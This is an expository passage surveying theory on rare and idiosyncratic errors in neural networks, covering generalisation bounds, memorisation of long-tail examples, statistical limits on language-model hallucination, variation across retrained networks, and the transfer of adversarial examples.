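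Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use much milder compression and cover models that people actually used. For two of Meta's LLaMA2 models, the limit on next-token error was 47.5% with 7 billion weights and 58.3% with 70 billion. However, the theorem only covers contexts that occur in the dataset, and bounds the model's error if the next token were drawn again, so it does not apply to a prompt that nobody has written before.

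Later bounds get tighter as models grow. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2, and their bound limits the loss on new tokens to at most 1.8 more than that. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

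*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much shorter way to describe a model. A "student" network generates batches of text, and a "teacher" network, which is learning from real data, selects one for the student to train on. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and the random seed can rebuild the finished student from the list of selections. Each selection takes few bits if the two networks nearly agree. This shorter description produced the tightest bounds yet for models with around a billion weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to models that learn from automatically checked answers, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) extends them to models that grade other models' work.

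The theorems usually cover a slightly modified version of the original model, and the modification matters for rare behaviour. Finzi and colleagues' modified model picks a token completely at random with probability α, which they set at about C/(1 + C), where C is roughly the model's compressed size per training token. In their worked example C is about 1/9, which makes α about 0.1. The modified model therefore picks about one token in ten this way, so its rare outputs are nothing like those of the original.

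Compression can also remove the oddities we want to study. When Lotfi and colleagues (2024) compressed small models increasingly severely, the models forgot random sequences of numbers far faster than sequences that followed a rule. A habit that a model picked up from a few strange documents may be more like a random sequence than one that follows a rule, in which case compression might remove it. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student, which tracks the teacher closely on average but need not share its rare habits.

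### What a perfect bound would leave open

Even if someone solved all these problems and found a bound exactly equal to the true error, the bound would not identify the inputs that the network gets wrong. Suppose the toy network, which rejects an input only if three features are all present, is always correct, and we train a new network on 50,000 examples of its answers. There is a 95% chance that no example has all three features, so training may well produce a network that always accepts. This network is wrong on every input with all three features, but its true error, and therefore the bound, is only one in a million. Like the limit from a clean test, the bound also holds only for the original distribution. If inputs with all three features become a thousand times more common, the errors do too.

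Bounds are only a little more informative about idiosyncratic behaviour. They depend on a network's training error and complexity, not on how training produced the network, so two networks that differ only in their random seeds can have the same bound and make different mistakes. However, if each has a true error of at most 1%, they can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. A low error rate therefore leaves little room for idiosyncrasy in a classifier, but the bound does not identify which inputs the networks disagree on. This argument also assumes that every input has one right answer, which open-ended requests to a chatbot do not have.

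The usual loss for language models makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives probability q to a token that never belongs at a certain position, and takes that probability from the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The loss on the correct token rises by −ln(1 − q), which is about q when q is small. A one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something terrible therefore adds only about 0.001 to the loss at that position, and a bound that allows the loss to rise by 1.8 cannot rule that out.

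Most of these theorems work for any score between two fixed limits, so we can choose what counts as an error and score an output as 1 if it is dangerous and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the rate of dangerous outputs, which removes the objection about the loss. However, with the square-root formula, getting the gap down to one in a million takes about 1.5 trillion examples, even for a single network chosen in advance.

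If the training data contain no failures, the bound is tighter. A network that fails at a rate above ε has a chance of at most exp(−εn) of getting through n examples without failing. For a class of |H| networks, the union bound then limits the failure rate to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n with confidence 1 − δ. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million examples for a single network chosen in advance (the rule of three), and about 7 billion for the class of networks that fit into 10,000 bits. Testing on new data is therefore a better way to find out how often a finished network fails, and the reason to calculate a bound is to understand why training works at all.

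Another reply is to prove a bound for each subgroup of inputs, so that good results on common inputs can't make up for bad results on rare ones. The same proof works, with n replaced by the number of training examples in the subgroup and with ln G added to ln|H| if there are G subgroups. Adding subgroups barely loosens the bound, since a thousand of them add only 6.9 to the 6,900 in our example. But if a subgroup makes up one input in a thousand, 50,000 training examples will include only about 50 from it, and the bound on the gap is then about 8. To bring it back to 0.26, we would need 50,000 examples from that subgroup alone, and so about 50 million in total. Subgroup bounds are therefore useful for fairly large minorities that someone has thought to define, but of little use for the rarest cases, which a network may have to memorise to get right, as Feldman's theorem suggests.

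Generalisation bounds can also cover adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Suppose we count a training image as an error if any change up to a certain size would make the network misclassify it. For a fixed network, each image still scores 0 or 1, so the same proof applies and limits the share of new images that such a change could make the network misclassify.

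This is an improvement because it covers inputs that are extremely improbable under the distribution but easy for an attacker to find. It has two main weaknesses. The first is that calculating the training error requires a proof that no change of the permitted size would fool the network, and a failed search for such a change isn't a proof. The second is that the guarantee covers only changes up to the permitted size. A request for a seahorse emoji is not a slightly altered version of an ordinary request, so this kind of bound would not have covered that mistake.

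### A mechanics of learning

Classical generalisation bounds hold for every distribution of data and for even the worst network in the class, but they limit only the average error over inputs. Some theorists, many of them influenced by physics, have given up these worst-case guarantees. They want to predict what usually happens when people train the usual kinds of networks on natural data.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue for this approach, which they call "learning mechanics", in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Their proposed theory would describe the course of training through coarse aggregate statistics, such as the average loss, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. They accept that networks favour simple functions, but think that only a close study of training can explain how this preference arises.

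Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and scaling laws, which are smooth curves relating loss to model size and the amount of data. Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Normally the best learning rate changes as networks get wider. Theorists found a way to scale the settings that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

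Simon and colleagues also emphasise how similar networks are. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They find this encouraging for theory, because behaviour that many systems share should depend mainly on what those systems have in common. But such a theory, like the minimal models Thompson describes, leaves out the details that might explain behaviour unique to one network. How much networks share is also uncertain, because the apparent similarity of their internal representations depends on how researchers measure it.

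The proposal also leaves out rare behaviour by design, since a failure on one input in a million hardly changes an aggregate statistic. The paper concedes that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, such as whether an output is an insult, without also studying networks' internal mechanisms. A statistical theory might still one day predict what share of networks will show a particular oddity, even if it could not predict which ones.

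The anonymous online critique *Quick Paper Review* finds the case for some theory of this kind stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. It objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts researchers already knew, and that engineers working on large language models report getting little use from it. It argues that even the method for setting learning rates could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. Its most relevant objection for rare and idiosyncratic behaviour is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network.

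I think this last criticism accurately describes what the theory can do, but it is not a strong objection to the theory, which was never meant for auditing.

A commenter on the review argued instead that deep learning theory is already sophisticated, and that its failure to explain the largest models suggests that much of what needs explaining lies in the data. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory of generalisation must take account of what the network is learning, and asked why we should assume that an adequate explanation exists at all. The commenter also drew a comparison with physics, where almost any collection of molecules will behave like a gas under the right conditions, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend heavily on the particular piece.

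## Memorising unusual training examples

Developers often train a network until it gets nearly every training example right, including the bizarre and mislabelled ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that learning labels that fit no pattern often improves accuracy on new data. The reasoning behind generalisation bounds makes learning them look like a mistake, because they make the network's description longer and seem to do nothing for that accuracy. The paper noted that networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right and often only 50–80% of new ones. They must therefore memorise many training examples, which means getting them right only because they were in the training set.

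### Why it pays to memorise examples seen once

Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and background. The mixture is long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. In the Zipf distribution, a standard example, the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The theory also assumes that a learner cannot reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

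A training set of n examples will then contain many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation. Learning a singleton's label is worthwhile if its subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, because the subpopulation is fairly likely to appear again, but almost useless if the frequency is far lower. A learner that has seen one example of each kind cannot distinguish them, so the best policy is to memorise both.

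Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so. For singletons,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong.

The "lowest achievable error" is that of the best possible learner with the same data. The cost per singleton, τ₁, is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

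Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the frequencies it might have. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula averages the possible values of α, weighting each by this probability (the n cancels). The proof assumes that labels carry no information about frequencies, so a learner that mislabels a singleton will be wrong, on average, on a share τ₁ of new data.

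An example adapted from Feldman's paper shows the size of the effect. Suppose a learner has 1,000 training examples. Half of all data comes from 500 "atypical" subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and half from 500,000 "outlier" subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average, 184 atypical subpopulations and 500 outlier subpopulations appear exactly once in the training data. Their average frequency is about 0.00027, so getting all 684 wrong adds about 18 percentage points to the learner's error. Nearly all of that comes from the 184 atypical subpopulations, because the 500 outliers together make up only 0.05% of new data. But the learner cannot get the benefit of memorising the atypical examples without memorising the outliers too.

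For 50,000 training examples drawn from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 subpopulations, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation. Each singleton the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

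This result depends on the shape of the tail of the subpopulation frequency distribution. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, almost all singletons are outliers and ignoring them barely increases the error. The theorem also extends to data with some wrong labels. The learner should memorise a singleton's label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though this means memorising some mistakes.

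Generalisation bounds cannot help a learner decide what to memorise. A bound that ignores how common the subpopulations are must hold even if every singleton is an outlier, so a learner that followed it would fit none of them. The theory also explains why methods that limit memorisation, such as compression, tend to reduce accuracy most on rare groups. Feldman cites a privacy method that prevents networks from relying on any single example. A network trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained normally.

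### Measuring memorisation by retraining

The theorem is about an idealised model of data, so it does not establish that real networks benefit from memorisation. Feldman tested this with Chiyuan Zhang, who had led the random-label experiment. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used two scores. The memorisation score of a training example i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, if trained with i) − P(correct on i, if trained without i),

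where the probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the seed. The influence score of i on a test example j is the same difference, but in the probability of getting j right.

Calculating these scores directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, because each image needs its own set of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. With 4,000 networks, each image is in about 2,800 training sets and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks can be used to score every image. If 95% of the networks trained on an image classify it correctly, and 15% of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.8.

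In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had scores above 0.25. The images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Memorisation played a much smaller role for handwritten digits, which vary less.

Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing a random 32%. This difference is fairly small, and it does not show whether each memorised image improved accuracy on a few similar images, as the theory predicts.

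The influence scores provide better evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 0.15. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs, which included 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those 888, only one training image had this effect. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for 2.4 points of the 2.5-point fall in overall accuracy.

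Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and such close matches would be rare in practice. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources.

These scores are averages over many networks, so they describe a training recipe and its data more than any single network. If an image has a score of 0.5, half of the networks may still get it wrong after training on it. The averages were fairly stable. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the search for pairs with new training runs, they found about 82% of the same pairs, and networks with different designs memorised similar sets of images.

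Memorised examples may also be useful beyond their own subpopulations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's theory and suggests that a network can handle new combinations of rare features it has memorised.

### How many facts are missing from the training data?

A learner can memorise only what is in its training data. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is a way to estimate how much is missing. Under this estimate, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind appeared exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species.

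The share of singletons estimates the probability that the next item is new because the two have nearly the same expected value. An item with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, on average, to the share of singletons in n observations. The probability that it is missing from those observations and then comes up next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. These differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare items, and both are tiny for common items, so the totals over all items are nearly equal. In the example with 1,000 training examples, both totals are about 68%. The estimate works for any distribution, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

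*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the Good–Turing estimate to "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. The paper considers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose half the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch that no other report mentions. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of all new lunch reports will describe lunches missing from the data.

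A model is calibrated, roughly speaking, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in text that often, on average. A calibrated model must therefore give a total probability of about one half to lunches it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods, and about half of the lunches it describes will be made up.

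The lower limit in their theorem is the share of facts seen exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are small when falsehoods far outnumber facts and there is plenty of data. The proof assumes that the training data is entirely true, that each document contains at most one fact, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that makes things up at almost exactly this rate, so a much higher limit can't hold in general.

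### The birthday example

That theorem has no prompts and no way for the model to decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. In their version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and the training text either gives that answer or replies "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

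error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies) and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million exchanges about birthdays, and 20 million of them give the birthday of a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 0.2. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so 2/|E| is about 0.0055, and the term with N is about 0.0146. If the model is calibrated, δ is 0, and the model gives a wrong date in at least 18% of its responses. A companion result shows that some calibrated model is wrong at most about 20.1% of the time, so the lower bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. With only a million exchanges and the same singleton rate, the lower bound would drop below 8%.

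The singletons are used only to estimate how often questions will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The model may get the singletons themselves right, having memorised them.

This calculation assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them, that each date can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. Kalai and Vempala were more cautious about their own simplifications, saying that some features of real text, such as several facts appearing in one document, might reduce errors.

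Calibration is the assumption that matters most. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated if the training text usually gives a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training on text favours calibration. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the model's more likely answers would reduce the loss, so training tends to make that adjustment. The resulting "base model" declines to answer only about as often as the text does.

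Later training can teach a model to decline to answer more often, so the limit does not apply to finished chatbots. Chatbots still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that expresses uncertainty.

Controlled simulations support the theory. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their false statements, as the theory suggests. *Innovation* (2026) argues that calibration is not essential. If a model gives any probability to statements absent from its training data, a fixed fraction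 of that probability will very likely fall on false ones.

### Facts that do not fit

Kalai and Vempala pointed out that their theory, which concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, does not explain why language models invent references to books and articles. Most publications appear many times, in catalogues, CVs and other papers. Kalai and Vempala suggested that the models might not have enough capacity to store so many facts.

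Guo and Li (2026) developed this idea into a theorem in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They consider a model with limited memory that has to separate a small set of true statements from a huge number of plausible false ones. Even with perfect data and ideal training, giving high confidence to some false statements uses the memory more efficiently than forgetting some facts or declining to answer. This account is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's, since a model can be wrong about one fact because it was never in the data and about another because it did not fit in memory.

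*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything a model gets right beyond chance must be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, which would be about 450 megabytes for a billion weights. Models trained on increasing amounts of text memorised until they were full, then memorised less as they began to generalise.

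Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight in a family of small models trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per weight in adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the figure from earlier work on factual knowledge at 2 to 4 bits per weight. Capacity seems to depend on the type of network and what it is memorising, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many facts a commercial model can hold.

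A model with 20 training tokens per weight and a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight can store less than 0.2 bits per token, so it can memorise only a small part of its training text. That part can still include very long passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the whole first Harry Potter book almost word for word from its opening words, probably because the training data contained so many copies of the book and quotations from it.

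The amount of memorisation researchers find depends on whether they measure the recitation of famous books or the memorisation of singletons. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the with-and-without comparison to text by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter score, which counts only recall beyond what general knowledge of the language would allow. This score never exceeds the with-and-without score.

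### The number of errors and their content

With access to the training data, a developer could in principle count the birthdays that appear only once and use that count to set a lower limit on a base model's error rate before training it. This limit predicts rare behaviour because it covers millions of questions that users hardly ever ask. Kalai and Vempala's version also gives a separate limit for each type of fact, so a developer can predict that a model will make up what someone ate for lunch more often than it makes up a capital city.

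The theory does not predict what a model will get wrong about a particular person. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. The theory cannot explain why the model gave these dates, because it assumes that nothing in the data favours one date over another. If a model tends to answer "1 January" when it lacks the information, the cause is something the theory leaves out.

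Feldman and Zhang's influence scores are more specific, since they can identify the one training image that a correct answer depends on. But they require thousands of training runs, and they do not show which wrong label a network would output if that image were missing.

Errors that do not come from missing or crowded-out facts are even harder to predict by counting singletons. There are only a few thousand emoji, and lists of them probably appear many times in the training data, so no one would have expected the seahorse mistake from such a count.

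## Which oddities reappear when another network is trained

Counting singletons gives the same prediction for every network trained on the same data, so it cannot distinguish errors that all of them will make from errors that only one will make. Retraining with new seeds tests this directly. If the odd behaviour appears in every new network, something in the training setup causes it, but if it appears in only some, the setup gives it a certain probability and chance events during training determine which networks show it.

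### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this kind of experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned 100 copies, meaning that they took the finished model and trained it further for one task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same weights except in a small final layer, and otherwise differed only in the order of the training examples. (Later experiments found that shared starting weights can even let one model pass traits on to another.)

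The 100 networks performed very similarly on new examples of the usual kind. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network relying on the shortcut will answer that it does. Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66%. Someone who compared two network designs by training each one once could have found a gap that large caused by the seed alone.

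Other failures did not depend on the seed. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", but all 100 networks almost always classified passive pairs like this as implications, and the best network got only 4% of them right. Every network also got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary examples wrong. Some of these arguably have wrong labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world. A researcher who had only one of the poorer networks would probably have taken its failures on passive and on swapped sentences for the same kind of mistake. Retraining shows that the training procedure reliably produces the failures on passive sentences but only sometimes produces those on swapped sentences.

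McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many equally good solutions, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The 100 networks fell into a group that used grammar and a group that relied on shared words, and the two groups lay in separate "basins". Roughly, two networks are in the same basin if gradually changing one's weights into the other's doesn't raise the loss much along the way. A network's score on the swapped sentences therefore reflected which strategy it had learned, not just lucky guesses.

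### When the data do not decide

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. This becomes a problem when those networks behave differently on other data, because the usual test gives no reason to prefer one to another.

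D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures that the training data make unavoidable. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse, and we should expect every retrained network to use it. But if the data favour neither of two strategies, retrained networks can differ. A new seed might therefore fix the second kind of failure but not the first.

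"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" examines how common underspecification is by comparing 50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. Two networks disagreed on about 16% of ordinary test images, but on 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar positions and settings.

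Networks designed for medical use had the same weakness. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed only in some initial weights. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The accuracy of a classifier for skin conditions also varied unusually across versions for one skin type, but D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory because the evidence was weaker (p = 0.03) and they had checked several skin types.

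### Differences that are only noise

Jordan (2023) found, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, that differences in accuracy between seeds on ordinary test data are mostly luck, so developers gain little by training many networks and keeping the best. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their accuracy on its 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. He then divided the test images into two halves. The networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their good scores were nearly all luck with particular images.

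Jordan explained the spread by supposing that a network's errors on different images are independent. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get image i wrong. If errors are independent, the variance of the score on n test images is

(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all the images.

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. Only the small excess is left to be explained by real differences in quality between networks, which Jordan estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.033 points. He also checked individual pairs of images. For one pair, 36.2% of networks got the first image right and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did.

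The variation matters if we care about more than average accuracy. Jordan's networks made about the same number of mistakes, but many were on different images, and those mistakes are idiosyncratic in the sense used here. They are also hard to predict because they are independent of each other, so knowing that a network misclassifies one of these images gives almost no help in guessing the others.

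The result has exceptions, and they fit the earlier experiments. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each and estimated that real differences in quality between runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning was unstable. For ImageNet classifiers, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Retrained networks do differ in quality on inputs unlike their training data, though Jordan could not explain why.

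### Similar answers, similar insides?

Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, as happened with BERT's two strategies on ordinary sentences. Comparing their internal workings is harder than comparing their answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks use the same mechanism without knowing what that mechanism is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, then compare the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. If networks A and B use the same mechanism, the representations of a variant of A should be as close to B's as to A's. The score is near 1 if variants are about equally close to both networks, and near 0 if they are consistently closer to their own original.

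Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose mechanisms they had built by hand to check whether a list contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list first, and others counted to find duplicates. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting. They then tested language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Pythia models averaged 0.73 against one another and GPT-2 models averaged 0.92, but the average between the two families was 0.13.

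The models in a family had different sizes, so they started from unrelated random weights. Their agreement suggests that the training recipe, not the initial weights, determines how a model does this task. But Sun and Toneva did not compare seeds directly. Completing such sentences is also a common skill that training strongly rewards, and the mechanism behind a rare error might vary much more.

How far networks agree internally also depends on their data, and Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, worked out this dependence exactly for a simple case. They considered two-layer networks that can learn only straight-line relationships, each trained on its own noisy sample of data. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input features. The correlation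 between what two such networks learn is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

If signal and noise are equally strong (S = 1), the correlation is 0.8 with five examples per feature, 0.5 with two and only 0.09 with 1.1, but it rises to 0.17 with half an example per feature. Agreement is lowest near α = 1, where each network has just enough freedom to fit its examples exactly, including their noise, which differs between networks. Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in simulations of ordinary networks trained on real data. More accurate networks were not always more alike internally, so we can't infer from a good test score that retraining would produce the same representations. Their networks differed in training data as well as seed, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of the seed alone.

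### An accident that turned out to be systematic

Adversarial examples can reappear when another network is trained. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found them by searching for the small change to an image that most increased a network's error. Such a change looks like meaningless speckle to a person. The same change also fooled a different network trained on other images from the same collection, which suggests that it does not just exploit a quirk in the first network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that these errors are not a random artefact of learning.

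This property, called transfer, has limits. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared two simple classifiers of handwritten 3s and 7s, one linear and one quadratic, and found that more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then added a clue to two central pixels that only the quadratic classifier could use, because the clue depended on the two pixels in combination. Both classifiers could still be fooled, but by different changes. Transfer therefore seems to require that networks rely on similar features of the input. A survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), reports a large study in which targeted examples, which are made to produce one particular wrong answer, did not transfer between networks of different designs. It may be easier to predict that an altered image will fool another network than to predict which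 wrong answer that network will give.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that transfer occurs because images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the correct label. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that predicts the label. A small alteration can replace the faint pattern typical of dogs with the one typical of cats, which fools any network that has learned the pattern.

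Their main experiment tested this by training a network on images that looked mislabelled. They took a training image, such as a photograph of a dog, and picked another class at random, such as "cat". They altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained classifier classified it as "cat", and then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it from scratch and tested that network on normal images with correct labels.

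The new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6% on the same tests. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have done little better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

In this version, the alteration might also have added a slight trace of something visibly cat-like, and the network might have learned from that. A stricter version removes most of this worry by giving all images of one class the same wrong label, so that, say, every dog is labelled "cat". Visible dog shapes then always go with the label "cat" in training, and a network that learned from them would call normal dogs cats and score worse than guessing. The new networks still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet images, which is hard to explain unless the faint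 patterns carry real information about normal images. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network designs that learned most from such altered images were most easily fooled by another network's adversarial examples, as they would expect from their explanation of transfer.

In "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When he trained new networks on these images with their wrong labels, the networks did not learn to classify normal images. Some adversarial examples are therefore accidents of a single network. This does not contradict the original experiment, which showed that useful patterns can cause adversarial errors but not that they cause all of them. Both kinds of adversarial example are small alterations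 that reliably change a given network's answer, so we can tell them apart only by trying the images on other networks.

Transfer does not show whether the faint patterns belong to the objects or to the way networks process images. Cameron Buckner discusses this question in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He accepts that the patterns help with prediction because, he reports, even the initially sceptical researchers in the *Distill* exchange replicated and extended the main findings. But artefacts can help with prediction too. A lens flare in a photograph is not an object in the scene, though it helps show where the sun was. Networks of similar design might share artefacts, just as different cameras produce lens flares. An error that recurs in every retrained network must come from something the networks have in common, which could be their design or the data.

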